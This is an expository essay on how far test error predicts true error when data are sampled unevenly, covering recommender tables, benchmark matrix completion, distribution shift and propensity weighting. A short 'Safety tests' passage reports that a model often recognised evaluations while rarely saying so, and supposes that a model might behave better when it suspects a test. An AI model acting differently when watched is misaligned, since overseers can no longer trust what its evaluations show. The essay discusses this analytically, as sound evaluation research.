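
When many models are equally good, they don't always disagree widely. Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. They built a dataset of 17,542 releases and searched for simple scoring rules that predict who will return to prison within five years. They found 78 rules with similar accuracy and similarly small differences in error rates between groups, although the rules gave quite different weights to the same facts about a person.

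The test set was the 1,881 people released in 2019, and all 78 rules made the same prediction for nearly 70% of them. Two randomly chosen rules agreed about a randomly chosen person 91% of the time. Singh and Castillo derive the lowest average agreement possible for a set of models with a given error rate, which occurs when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over people. For 78 rules that are each wrong about 35% of people, this minimum is about 54%. The actual rules agreed more often because they tended to be wrong about the same people.

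The 91% figure applies only to the rules the search found, not to the whole Rashomon set. Singh and Castillo required that a worse record never lower a person's risk score, and they kept only the rules with the smallest differences between groups. They suggest these requirements may explain why other researchers have found more disagreement on similar data.

Models that agree closely can also be inaccurate. The study's basic scoring rules, before the search for fairer ones, classified 76% of training cases correctly but only about 65% of test cases. One likely reason is that, for people released between 2015 and 2018, the training data could include those who had already returned to prison but not those who hadn't, because their five years weren't up. About 55% of the people in the training data had reoffended, compared with 29% in the test set. Models trained on the same skewed sample can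 share its bias and still agree with one another.

### Is a collection of facts like a table of ratings?

Nickel extends the impossibility argument to language models that answer questions about the world, where the recorded facts are an uneven sample of all facts. The comparison works well for facts that follow general patterns. Suppose a table lists people's country of birth, country of residence and main language, and everyone in the recorded data lives in the country where they were born. One model predicts language from country of birth, and another from country of residence. They agree on every test question, including those held out from training, but disagree about many migrants. As in the ratings tables, more questions about the same kind of people would not help us choose between the models.

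The comparison is weaker for facts that don't follow from other facts. A model that has never read a person's birthday can only guess, and it will be right about once in 365 attempts. We can therefore predict its error on missing birthdays quite accurately, even though we can't predict the birthdays themselves. Nickel's theorem about tables assumes limited rank, but a column of birthdays has no obvious pattern that a few hidden factors could capture.

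Facts are also easier to check than tastes. Nobody can look up how a user would rate a film they haven't seen, but an obscure mayor's birthplace may be in a local archive. A tester could draw names at random from a list of mayors and find their birthplaces, which would restore the ordinary guarantee for that list. This may take a lot of work, but it is possible, whereas an undetermined rating can't be estimated from the existing data. A language model may also have read facts that are missing from the benchmark.

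How much the uneven coverage matters depends on the questions people will ask. In a made-up example, a model answers 90% of questions about famous people correctly and 30% of questions about everyone else. It will score about 90% on a benchmark that covers only famous people. If four in five of users' questions are about famous people, its true accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. If everyone counts equally and one person in a hundred is famous, its true accuracy is about 31%. Nickel's argument is therefore most relevant when the target gives substantial weight to subjects that few people have written about, and the questions about them are ones that people answer using general patterns.

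### Predicting benchmark scores that nobody measured

Benchmark scores for language models also form a table much like MovieLens, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most entries are missing because running every benchmark on every model is expensive. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collects 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which fill 23.3% of the table. It predicts the rest with a method called BenchPress, which adjusts for each model's and each benchmark's average and then assumes that two hidden factors are enough to predict the scores. The first factor in the completed table roughly measures general ability. The second separates benchmarks for coding and long documents from those for web search and competition mathematics.

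Judged by counts alone, this table constrains a rank-two model much better than MovieLens 100k constrains a rank-50 model. A rank-two model of a table this size has only 430 free parameters, about a sixth of the number of scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also removed models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than eight, so every row and column easily meets the k-core condition for rank two. Before this filtering and the merging of near-duplicates, the table had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, and only 7.6% of it was filled.

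The evidence for rank two is reasonable but not conclusive. Two factors predicted hidden scores best but, as with MovieLens, that may only reflect how sparse the data are. In parts of the table without gaps, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation, but these parts are small. The one with the most benchmarks has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and once we subtract each benchmark's average, six models can differ in at most five independent ways.

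When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, the median error of their predictions was 4.6 points. The completed table correctly ordered 92.1% of pairs of models whose scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points. This is accurate enough to be useful, but it was measured only on published scores. The other 8,568 entries could differ, because developers may skip benchmarks on which their models do badly, and hiding published scores wouldn't reveal this. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that popular models and benchmarks are over-represented, which violates the uniform sampling that the standard guarantees for matrix completion require.

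They also ran a stricter test on 27 models, training BenchPress each time only on models released earlier. The median error was 4.83 points after they revealed five of a new model's scores, and 2.57 after they revealed ten. But these medians include the revealed scores, counted as predictions with no error. For a model with 25 published scores, revealing ten therefore sets ten of the 25 errors to zero, and the median is only the third smallest of the 15 errors on actual predictions. Much of the improvement from five to ten revealed scores could come from this way of counting.

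### Holding out a whole family of models

Another weakness of a random split here is that developers release models in families, so hiding one model's scores usually leaves its close relatives in the training data. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) measured how much this matters on 11 tables of scores. Smola chose five benchmarks, predicted each held-out model's other scores from its results on those five, and computed R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. The comparison below covers five of the 11 tables.

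| Table of scores | Random models held out | Whole families held out |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a knowledge test in 57 subjects | 0.919 | 0.899 |
| MTEB, tasks for text-embedding models | 0.767 | 0.621 |
| Epoch AI's benchmark data | 0.475 | 0.369 |
| HELM Lite | 0.719 | 0.382 |
| HELM Classic | 0.541 | 0.683 |

Predictions were worse for unseen families on eight of the 11 tables. The difference was small on MMLU, where most models do well or badly across all subjects, and large on HELM Lite. On HELM Classic, predictions were better for unseen families, but four families are too few to conclude much. Smola gives no confidence intervals for these comparisons, and the two columns average the results in slightly different ways. The real difference on MMLU is probably larger, because some models' names don't reveal their family, so those models stayed in the training data.

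New kinds of benchmark cause a similar problem. Smola pooled scores from nine leaderboards and chose five benchmarks without using any information about one group of related benchmarks. The chosen five predicted scores in that group no better than five picked at random from outside it, with an R² of about 0.28 in both cases.

Smola also tested an earlier version of the BenchPress table, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks. If the estimated correlations between benchmarks had been exactly right, one way of choosing five benchmarks would have given an R² of 0.756. On held-out models, the actual R² was −0.085, slightly worse than always predicting the average. Too few models had scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations well. On the MMLU table, which has no missing scores, the corresponding values were 0.921 and 0.920.

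Smola's result shows how far a reassuring figure calculated from a sparse table can be from the result on new rows. It doesn't refute the 4.6-point error that Zeng and Papailiopoulos report, since Smola used a different prediction method, a smaller table and a measure that penalises large errors more heavily. Held-out scores were enough to expose the problem here, but this check isn't possible for combinations of model and benchmark that nobody ever reports.

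### Safety tests

In safety testing, the test situations are the sample, and the situations a model meets after release are the target. The two can differ simply because a model can often tell when it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. These figures don't show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. But if a model did, adding more tests that it recognised would keep producing good results without measuring how it behaves when it suspects nothing.

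## Is it reasonable to treat every fitting model as equally likely to be right?

Lemma 2 treats the real table as a random draw in which every possible world is equally likely. Nickel chose this uniform distribution to assume as little as possible. Suppose we want to know whether people's tastes have ten factors or fifty, and we compare a rank-10 model with a rank-50 model on held-out ratings. If the test error is a good estimate of the true error only when tastes have at most ten factors, we need to know the answer before we can interpret the comparison. More generally, a test that is valid only under some assumption about the world can't check that assumption without circular reasoning.

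This is a good argument for assuming little, but it doesn't single out the uniform distribution. Take the four-by-four table in which all eight observed ratings are 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. At rank one, the lower-left ratings are 3t and the upper-right ratings are 3/t, and both can range from 1.8 to 5. If every value of the lower-left ratings is equally likely, they exceed 3 with probability 2/3.2, or 62.5%. If every value of the upper-right ratings is equally likely instead, those ratings exceed 3 with probability 62.5%. The lower-left ratings are then below 3, so they exceed 3 with probability 37.5%. The observed ratings are symmetric between the two corners, so they give no reason to prefer either version of "equally likely".

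The starting probabilities matter more here than in most statistical problems, because collecting more data doesn't correct them. In the half-empty table of comedy fans and horror fans, the rank-one assumption leaves two possible worlds, one where everyone likes every film and one where people like only their own genre. Someone who gives the first world a probability of 90% can estimate that a model predicting 1 everywhere has no error, and will be right with probability 90%. By Nickel's definition, the set-up is then test-valid for δ = 0.1. But if people's choice of films doesn't depend on their tastes, both worlds produce the same recorded ratings, so more ratings of comedies by comedy fans wouldn't change the 90%. Someone who started at 50% would stay there too, and the two would never agree about the model's true error.

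So it isn't reasonable to believe literally that all fitting tables are equally likely, and we shouldn't read Lemma 2's probability of zero as a forecast. The two-world argument is still valid, but it applies only when we aren't justified in ruling out either world. The remaining question is what could justify ruling one out.

### Which fitting table is the simplest?

The most common answer is that simpler worlds deserve more weight. Nickel already does much of this by limiting the rank, but tables of equal rank can still differ. In the four-by-four table of 1s, the completions with t = 1 and t = 5 both have rank one, so we need a second measure of simplicity to choose between them.

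The nuclear norm is a popular measure of a table's simplicity. Any table is a sum of rank-one patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. The rank is the number of patterns with nonzero strength, and the nuclear norm is the sum of the strengths. For the rank-one completions with positive t, the nuclear norm is 2(t + 1/t), which is 4 at t = 1 and 10.4 at t = 5. Preferring a small norm therefore selects the completion with t = 1, which predicts that everyone would give every film a 1.

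If we drop the limit on the rank, the tie returns. When all eight blanks hold the same number c, the singular values are 2|1 + c| and 2|1 − c|. Their sum, the nuclear norm, is 4 for every c from −1 to 1, and no completion has a smaller one. The table of all 1s therefore ties with the table that has 0 in every blank and the table that has −1 in every blank.

The preference also depends on where the rating scale starts. Suppose we allow rank two for the table of 3s and define the simplest fit to its eight known ratings as the completion with the smallest sum of squares. If ratings run from 1 to 5, the simplest fit fills every blank with 1, the lowest rating allowed. If we first subtract 3 from every rating, which doesn't change anyone's tastes, the simplest fit fills every blank with 0, which is a 3 on the original scale.

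Low rank and small norm can even conflict. Take a two-by-two table with 1s in the upper-right and lower-left corners, 0 in the lower right, and an unknown entry x in the upper left. The nuclear norm is √(x² + 4), which is smallest at x = 0. The rank is two whatever x is, but as x grows, one singular value grows and the other shrinks towards zero, so the table gets closer to rank one. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (Razin, 2024) proves that on some completion problems, with probability at least one half over the random starting values, gradient descent drives every norm towards infinity while the rank essentially falls to its minimum.

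To justify a particular preference, we need evidence that tables of this kind tend to satisfy it. If researchers had collected the missing ratings for many similar tables and found the small-norm completion close to the truth each time, that would be a good reason to expect the same of the next table. Without such data, choosing t = 1 because it looks tidier is a guess about how comedy fans feel about horror films.

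### What gradient descent finds

Real recommenders don't pick a fitting table at random, and the tables they find are often simple. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers in small steps to reduce its error. For a table, a common approach is to write the prediction as a product AB, where A holds the users' factors and B holds the films' factors, and to start training with both close to zero. The number of factors doesn't have to be limited.

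Each step changes A by an amount proportional to B, and B by an amount proportional to A, so at first both grow exponentially. Patterns that are stronger in the observed entries grow faster. Suppose one pattern is twice as strong as another and both start at 10⁻⁸. By the time the stronger one has grown by a factor of a hundred million, to about 1, the weaker one has grown by a factor of only ten thousand, to 10⁻⁴. The model is then almost exactly rank one. If that isn't enough to fit the ratings, the next pattern grows, and the rank rises by one.

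In one experiment in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024) hid a single entry of a four-by-four table of rank three. Only the value 1.2 in that entry keeps the rank at three. From large starting values, training almost always produced a table of rank four. As they made the starting values smaller, the fourth singular value shrank towards zero.

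Bai and colleagues found that when the sample graph was connected, training from small starting values consistently reached a table of the lowest possible rank. This result is experimental, and they leave its proof to others. When the graph was not connected, training generally missed the lowest rank. In one three-by-three example, the four corners were 1, 3, 3 and 9, the centre was 5, and the other four entries were missing. Infinitely many rank-one tables fit these numbers, but training returned a table of rank two.

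This happens because training splits into separate problems. A user's factors change only in response to films that the user has rated, so the two pieces of the graph never influence each other. Training fits the corners first and the centre later, and nothing aligns the factors of the two pieces. The missing entries combine factors from both pieces, so they depend on the random starting values. In Bai and colleagues' example, different seeds gave different values for these entries, and using smaller starting values did not make the results converge.

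Our four-by-four table falls under a special case that Bai and colleagues prove, where the graph is unconnected but every piece is fully observed. If training from ever smaller starting values converges to a fitting table, that table has the smallest possible nuclear norm. Any c from −1 to 1 in the blanks gives this minimum. Gradient descent would therefore never return the table with t = 5, but depending on the seed, it could return anything from "comedy fans like horror as much as comedy" to the exact opposite.

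Even if a training method always returned the same table, we wouldn't know that model's true error. Suppose it always chose t = 1. The model's mean squared error would be 0 if the real t is 1, and 4.16 if the real t is 5. Nickel's probabilities are about which world is real, whereas a tendency of the training method affects which model we get.

The kind of model that training tends to produce is more likely to be right only if the world tends to follow rules of that kind. Razin reports that many researchers attribute the success of neural networks to such a match, between the simplicity of the models that training produces and the simplicity of natural data. Some evidence supports this, since Razin and collaborators could fit standard image datasets with predictors of extremely low rank. But the fit doesn't establish that cases outside those datasets follow the same simple rule.

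When gradient descent recovered the true table in Bai and colleagues' experiments, that table was often the only one of the lowest rank that fit the data. They drew 100 random ten-by-ten tables of rank one and revealed 19 entries of each, the fewest that can determine such a table. Training recovered the tables accurately when the sample graph was connected and much less accurately when it wasn't. If the graph is connected and the table has no zeros, only one rank-one table fits, so a preference for low rank was enough to find it. At higher ranks, several tables of the same lowest rank can fit even when the graph is connected, as happened in another of their examples, and training then ends at one of them.

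### Accuracy on the line

Perhaps the strongest reason to doubt Nickel's pessimism is that test scores often predict performance well in practice, even on cases that differ from those in the test set. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained and evaluated more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour rules to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on an ordinary test set against its accuracy on data from a different distribution. For many pairs of datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a line. Across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the ordinary test score explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected set of similar photographs.

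If the real world were drawn uniformly from all the possible ones, we would have no reason to expect such lines. They are good evidence that many real changes of distribution are orderly. They also make the test score useful for its most common purpose, choosing between models.

The line is usually not the one on which both accuracies are equal, though. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the fitted slopes and intercepts on a scale that stretches out accuracies close to 0% and 100%. Using those figures, a model with 95% accuracy on the ordinary test would have about 84% on the new CIFAR-10 photographs. Its error would rise from 5% to about 16%, which we can't work out from the ordinary test set without knowing the line. Finding the line normally takes labelled cases from the new distribution, and with those we could measure the error directly.

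Baek and colleagues found a method that often gets around this problem. They counted how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer, which requires no labels. Agreement on the new data, plotted against agreement on the ordinary test set, also fell on a line. Where the fit was close, this line had nearly the same slope and intercept as the line for accuracy. We can therefore find the line from unlabelled cases and use it to estimate accuracy on the new distribution from a test score. On datasets where the pattern held, the estimated error was off by 2 percentage points or less on average. The table gives R² for both lines.

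| New data | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2 (newly collected photographs) | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10-C (artificial fog) | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| FMoW (satellite images from later years) | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras in new places) | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from a new hospital) | 0.263 | 0.226 |

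In the last two rows, the fit was poor for both agreement and accuracy, so a poor fit for agreement can also be a reason not to trust the line, though no theorem guarantees this. The close match between the two lines appeared only for neural networks. Garg and colleagues proved that no method can work for every shift without assumptions, and Baek and colleagues accept this.

A close fit across thousands of models is also consistent with the disagreement between near-identical copies described in the previous section. Miller and colleagues' models ranged from poor to excellent, and over such a range a good score separates strong methods from weak ones, but it may not distinguish between 50 copies of ResNet-50 whose ordinary accuracies differ by a tenth of a point.

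### Where the line breaks

On Camelyon17, a dataset for finding tumours in tissue images, Miller and colleagues' models that were 95% accurate on the hospitals in the training data ranged from about 50% to 95% on a new hospital. Random guessing would get about 50%, so the test score was almost useless for predicting whether a model would work there. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases, on Camelyon17 and four of five other datasets, in which models with better in-distribution (ID) test scores did worse out of distribution (OOD).

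*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) later tested how widely the pattern holds by comparing ten methods of predicting performance on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. Each method was scored by how well it ranked the models, from 1 for a perfect ranking to −1 for a reversed one. Baek and colleagues' agreement method scored above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, but its scores ranged from 0.996 on ImageNet-V2 to −0.637 on Camelyon17. Garg and colleagues' confidence threshold scored above 0.7 on 19 datasets but only 0.05 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays.

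All ten methods did badly when the target was a subgroup in which a familiar shortcut fails. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, most blond people in the training data are women. Models learn to use sex as a clue to hair colour and then very confidently label blond men as not blond. None of the methods reached 0.7 there. When all the models have learned the same wrong rule, they can confidently agree on the wrong answer, so confidence and agreement are poor guides.

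Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that a strong overall correlation between ordinary test accuracy and accuracy on new data can hide failures to generalise. They trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality and tested them on images from a hospital system that the training data didn't include. Across all 71,433 new images, accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with ordinary test accuracy. They then searched for a large subset with the lowest possible correlation and found one of 55,000 images (77%) where it was −0.60, meaning that models with better ordinary test accuracy tended to do worse on those images.

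This is possible because gains on the remaining 23% of images can outweigh losses on the other 77%. If a model loses one point of accuracy on the 77% and gains ten points on the 23%, its overall accuracy rises by about 1.5 points.

A search for reversals will find more of them than random sampling would. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against the most obvious error by choosing the images with one group of models and measuring the correlation with another. Random subsets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation. The reversible part ranged from three quarters of the X-rays to about 6% of the images in PACS, a collection of drawings, paintings and photographs. The subsets matter most when they match a recognisable group. In wildlife photographs, the selected animals were more often partly hidden or photographed in infrared. Among the X-rays, models that were better overall did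 worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. A clinic that mainly treats such patients could choose the wrong model by picking the one with the best test score.

The many neat lines may arise because researchers have mostly studied mild shifts. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on shortcuts. They find that most leading benchmarks still show accuracy on the line, which suggests that these benchmarks don't meet the conditions.

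The evidence from 2026 is mixed too. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model's ordinary test loss predicted its loss on unfamiliar data, in this case computer code, better than several measures of the model's internal geometry. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines data pooled from several sources, where the link between a record's source and its label changes after training. Accuracy on the worst-served group in the ordinary test did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after the change, although this result comes from only five random seeds. The size of the change was a much better predictor of worst-group accuracy after the change.

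These studies justify some confidence when a new shift resembles ones on which the line has held, such as new photographs of familiar objects. That confidence rests on past results, all of which required labels from the second distribution. Hardly any such results exist for the missing entries in a table of ratings. The closest is the comparison on KuaiRec's almost complete table, which gave negative correlations, though biased sampling was probably not the only cause.

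### Films that people will actually be shown

Much of Nickel's conclusion depends on weighting every user-film pair equally. A recommender that is very bad at predicting how a teenager would rate a 1940s documentary may still serve that teenager very well. We can quantify how much the weighting matters using the earlier limit of w/2 on the guaranteed error, where w is the share of the target's weight that falls on undetermined entries.

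Suppose a site has 1,000 films, and the data determine 100 of each user's ratings. With equal weights, w is 0.9, and any estimate of the true error could be off by as much as 0.45. Suppose instead that the site only ever shows each user a fixed list of 50 films, and the data determine 45 of those ratings. If the target includes only these films, w is 0.1 and this figure falls to 0.05. If the target is the next batch of ratings that the unchanged site will collect, the sampling and target distributions are the same, and Hoeffding's bound applies without any assumption about tastes. Nickel accepts that we can make valid inferences about the sampling distribution.

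The change helps much less when the model under test decides what people see. In the table of 3s, a model with t = 5/3 predicts 5 stars when users 3 and 4 watch films 1 and 2, and 1.8 stars when users 1 and 2 watch films 3 and 4. If everyone would really give every film a 3, the model's average error over all sixteen entries is 0.8 stars. But if the site recommends only films with a predicted rating of at least 4, it will recommend films 1 and 2 to users 3 and 4 and nothing else, and each of those predictions is 2 stars too high. Narrowing the target to what people are shown has made the true error two and a half times as large, while the test error is still zero.

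The mechanism in this extreme example applies generally. A recommender puts the films with the highest predictions at the top, so films that it overrates are more likely to get there than films that it underrates. A new recommender will also choose some films that the old one never showed, for which the old data are thinnest. Evaluating only on the items likely to be shown is therefore safe for monitoring a system that stays as it is, but risky when deciding whether to replace it.

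We must also choose whose errors count. If we weight the target by past activity, heavy users dominate it. In the earlier example, the 900 light users would carry only about 8% of the weight and the 100 heavy users would carry the rest. A company that earns its money from viewing hours might accept that, but a public library probably shouldn't. Weighting all user-film pairs equally doesn't reflect what most users need, but it prevents a system from looking good merely because it ignores the people and films with few ratings. A sensible compromise might weight users equally and films by how likely each user is to consider them, though we would have to estimate those likelihoods.

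### Does a guarantee relative to a model class help?

This is a form of the problem of induction, which David Hume raised in the eighteenth century when he asked what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer a partial answer in their discussion of the no-free-lunch theorems. Those theorems treat a learning algorithm as working from data alone, so any preference for one prediction over another has to be built into the algorithm and justified. But most standard algorithms also need a model class, such as all tables of rank two. The user chooses a new class for each problem, and that choice contains the assumption about the world.

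We can then justify the algorithm relative to the class of models. Given enough random cases, a good algorithm finds a model whose error is close to the lowest in the class. This is true even if the class is badly chosen, although its best model is then bad too. This gives us a reason to trust some algorithms more than others without assuming that the world is simple.

The usual guarantee, however, covers only further cases from the distribution that supplied the data, so it doesn't extend to the missing ratings. In the four-by-four table of 1s, the models with t = 1 and t = 5 both have zero error on the kind of entry that gets observed, so they tie as the best rank-one models by that standard. To say anything about the missing ratings, we have to assume that the real table has rank one and that only one rank-one table fits the observed entries. The first assumption is a belief about the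 world, of the kind Hume asked about, and the second is false for this table.

Nickel is right that conclusions that hold only if a model's assumptions are right are much weaker than those from a proper random test, but calling them close to uninformative seems too harsh. The reasoning is circular only if nothing but the held-out ratings supports the assumption. On LaunchCast, 400 listeners' ratings of random songs separately supported the assumption about which songs people choose to rate. This assumption greatly improved predictions for other listeners, which no test on self-selected ratings could have shown.

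## What kind of test sample makes the test error informative?

The most reliable fix is to draw the test entries at random from the target distribution. Suppose a researcher picks 1,000 entries of a table at random, finds out their real values, and counts how many a fixed model gets wrong. By Hoeffding's bound, the share of mistakes is within 0.043 of the share over the whole table, with 95% confidence. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the table, so 1,000 entries work as well for ten million users as for 943. If the researcher tests 100 fixed models on the same entries, the margin grows only to 0.064 for all of them at once, at the same confidence level.

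A small group needs its own test sample. In a table like MovieLens 100k, 1,000 random entries would include only about seven from the rows of the seven homemakers. To estimate the model's error for homemakers to within 0.043, the researcher would have to draw another 1,000 entries from those rows alone.

*Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) gives a similar guarantee that needs fewer labelled cases when the model's average score is close to 0 or 1. For a model that is wrong on 2% of 1,000 entries, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.009.

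Talwar's main concern is test cases that the developer may already have used for training, which is hard to rule out when a model was trained on much of the internet. Without fresh cases, accurate testing is possible only if a small number of cases carry nearly all of the target's weight. The proof compares a model that is right on every case with one that is right only on the test cases. For a table the size of MovieLens 100k with equal weights, this means 100,000 ratings the developer may have seen can't guarantee an expected error in the estimate below about 0.47.

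Some targets are concentrated enough to avoid this problem. Talwar cites a collection of Reddit posts in which 10,000 words make up nearly 93% of all word occurrences. A tester could check a text-to-speech system on those words even if its developer had used all of them.

Unlabelled cases can't replace labels. Talwar proves that if the labels fit more than one labelling rule, the evaluator's error can't shrink to zero, however many more predictions the evaluator requests from the model. In the four-by-four table of 1s, we could get all eight missing predictions from a model and still not know whether the real t is 1 or 5.

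### Measuring an average or filling every row

Under Nickel's Corollary 2, both larger datasets and small benchmarks are prohibitively inefficient. This doesn't contradict the points above, because the corollary concerns a different task. Its benchmark has to give every row and column enough observations to meet the k-core condition, so that a model's assumptions might determine the remaining entries.

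Nickel's example has ten million nodes, which we can think of as users. The number of ratings per user follows a power law with α = 2.5 and a minimum of five. The share of users with at least 100 ratings is then (5/100)^2.5, or about 0.06%, so more than 9.9 million users have too few for a table of rank 100. Bringing them all up to 100 would take about 917 million more ratings. This is in line with the exact-recovery results summarised in *Generalization Bounds for Semi-supervised Matrix Completion with Distributional Side Information* (Ledent, Soo and Nong, 2025), which require on the order of n × r random entries for a table of size n and rank r, or a billion here.

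Measuring one model's average error over the same table takes 1,000 random entries, which Nickel doesn't dispute. The second half of Corollary 2 is therefore a good argument against extrapolating from a benchmark that covers only part of the table, but not against using a small random sample of the whole table.

### How long until a random user turns up?

The other half of the corollary is about scaling, which means recording more of whatever the system produces. Nickel asks how many draws it would take, on average, for a randomly chosen node to appear once. For the same ten million nodes, the paper's answer is at least 2 × 10²¹ draws, or 200 trillion per node, but this figure appears to rest on a mistake.

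If each draw picks node i with probability pᵢ, the average wait for that node is 1/pᵢ draws. That step is correct. For pᵢ, Nickel then uses

pᵢ = α × 5^α / i^(α+1),

where i is the node's position in a list from 1 to ten million. This is the formula for the density of the power law, which describes how common it is for a node to have i observations. It is not the probability of drawing the i-th node. For the first node, it gives a "probability" of about 140. For the node halfway down the list, it gives about 5 × 10⁻²², which is where the 2 × 10²¹ comes from.

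We can redo the calculation by assuming that a node's chance of being drawn is proportional to its number of observations, d, under the stated law. The mean of d is 5α/(α − 1), or 8.33, so ten million nodes have about 83 million observations in total, and a node with d of them waits 83 million/d draws. The average of 1/d over all nodes is α/(5(α + 1)), or one seventh. The minimum of five cancels, which leaves

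average wait = n × α²/(α² − 1) = 10⁷ × 6.25/5.25 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁷.

So it takes about 12 million draws to see a random node once, fewer than the 83 million the example already assumes. The number of draws needed also grows in proportion to the number of nodes, not to its 3.5th power as in the corollary.

Filling every row by scaling still takes a lot of data. Raising the least active users from five ratings to an expected 100 would take a dataset 20 times as large, with about 1.7 billion ratings. A researcher who could choose which users to ask would still need about a billion in total, so passive collection is wasteful but not hopeless. The calculation assumes that new ratings keep arriving in the same proportions and don't repeat old entries. Passive collection would never produce a rating for a user and film that the system would not bring together.

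### Getting answers for random entries

Picking 1,000 random entries is easy, but most of them pair a user with a film they haven't seen. LaunchCast could play its listeners a thirty-second clip, but a film takes about two hours to watch. Collecting 1,000 ratings would therefore take about 2,000 hours of viewing, much of it spent on films that people would have avoided. Asking users how much they want to see a film is much faster, but it doesn't measure how they would rate the film after watching it.

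People may also refuse to give a rating. Suppose the researcher asks for 1,000 random ratings, 700 people answer, and the model is wrong about 140 of them. Its error is 20% among those who answered, but its error over the whole sample could be anywhere from 14%, if it is right about everyone who refused, to 44%, if it is wrong about all of them. Asking ten times as many people would not narrow this range if 30% still refused. The model may well be wrong more often about the people who refused, because people probably refuse most often when the film is unlike anything they normally watch.

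Finally, someone paid to watch a film may judge it differently from someone who chose it. Reassuringly, LaunchCast listeners who rated the same song both when asked and on their own initiative gave it similar ratings. But this is not evidence about songs that people would never have rated unprompted.

*Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) notes that many methods for correcting biased data need some clean data, which is often impractical to collect. But the obstacle is usually the cost of each answer rather than the number of answers needed. A company that can afford a few thousand careful interviews can measure its model's average error on any population willing to be interviewed.

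### What a live experiment samples

Companies can also experiment on their users. In an A/B test, a platform randomly assigns users to different versions of its recommender and compares the results. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes such tests as largely inaccessible to academics, who therefore rely on historical data.

Random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable, but it doesn't make the films they see a random sample of all films. The experiment tests each version on the films it recommends. That is the right sample for deciding which of the two versions to keep, since users will keep seeing the films that version recommends. It doesn't estimate either model's error over the whole table, and testing a third model that recommends different films would require a new experiment.

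Some platforms also randomise the items themselves. In *ACT* (2025), the system fills prominent positions with two random candidates for a small fraction of requests. An earlier stage of the recommender nominates the pool of candidates. Randomising removes the usual selection bias within that pool, but an item that is never nominated still cannot appear.

Netflix does something similar when choosing the artwork and video previews that advertise its titles. According to *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026), the company sends a small share of traffic to a policy that picks among the candidate images or previews at random, with probabilities it sets and records. It can then reweight the results to evaluate a new model without deploying it.

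### Weighting ratings by how rare they are

This kind of reweighting is called inverse-propensity scoring, where an entry's propensity is its chance of being observed. If the target has N equally weighted entries and entry i has chance pᵢ, the estimate is

weighted error = (1/N) × the sum, over observed entries, of lossᵢ/pᵢ.

Suppose a table has 10,000 entries. In 2,000 of them, the film belongs to the user's favourite genre, and each of these entries has a 50% chance of being observed. The other 8,000 each have a 5% chance. A model is wrong on 10% of the first group and 60% of the second, so its true error is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.50.

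On average, the data will include 1,000 ratings from the first group, with 100 mistakes, and 400 from the second, with 240 mistakes. The ordinary test error is 340/1,400, or 0.24. With weighting, each mistake in the first group counts as two and each in the second as twenty, so the weighted error is (200 + 4,800)/10,000, or 0.50.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, tested the method on a version of MovieLens 100k with every entry known. They revealed about 5% of the entries, setting the probability of revealing each one so as to reproduce the mix of stars in the original data, and scored five artificial sets of predictions. The table shows the mean absolute error in stars, with the two estimates averaged over 50 random selections of entries.

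| Predictions | True error | Ordinary estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, except that some 1s become 5s | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Correct, except that some 4s become 5s | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |
| One star too low, with 1s becoming 5s | 2.579 | 1.168 | 2.581 |
| Random errors, larger for low ratings | 1.306 | 0.912 | 1.304 |
| 3 for ratings up to 3, and 4 for the rest | 1.320 | 0.387 | 1.314 |

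The ordinary estimate puts the first two sets in the wrong order. Both change the same number of ratings, but turning a 1 into a 5 is four times as large a mistake as turning a 4 into a 5. The ordinary estimate misses most of the larger mistakes because few 1s were revealed. We can infer from the third row that 1s made up about 53% of the full table but only about 6% of the revealed entries.

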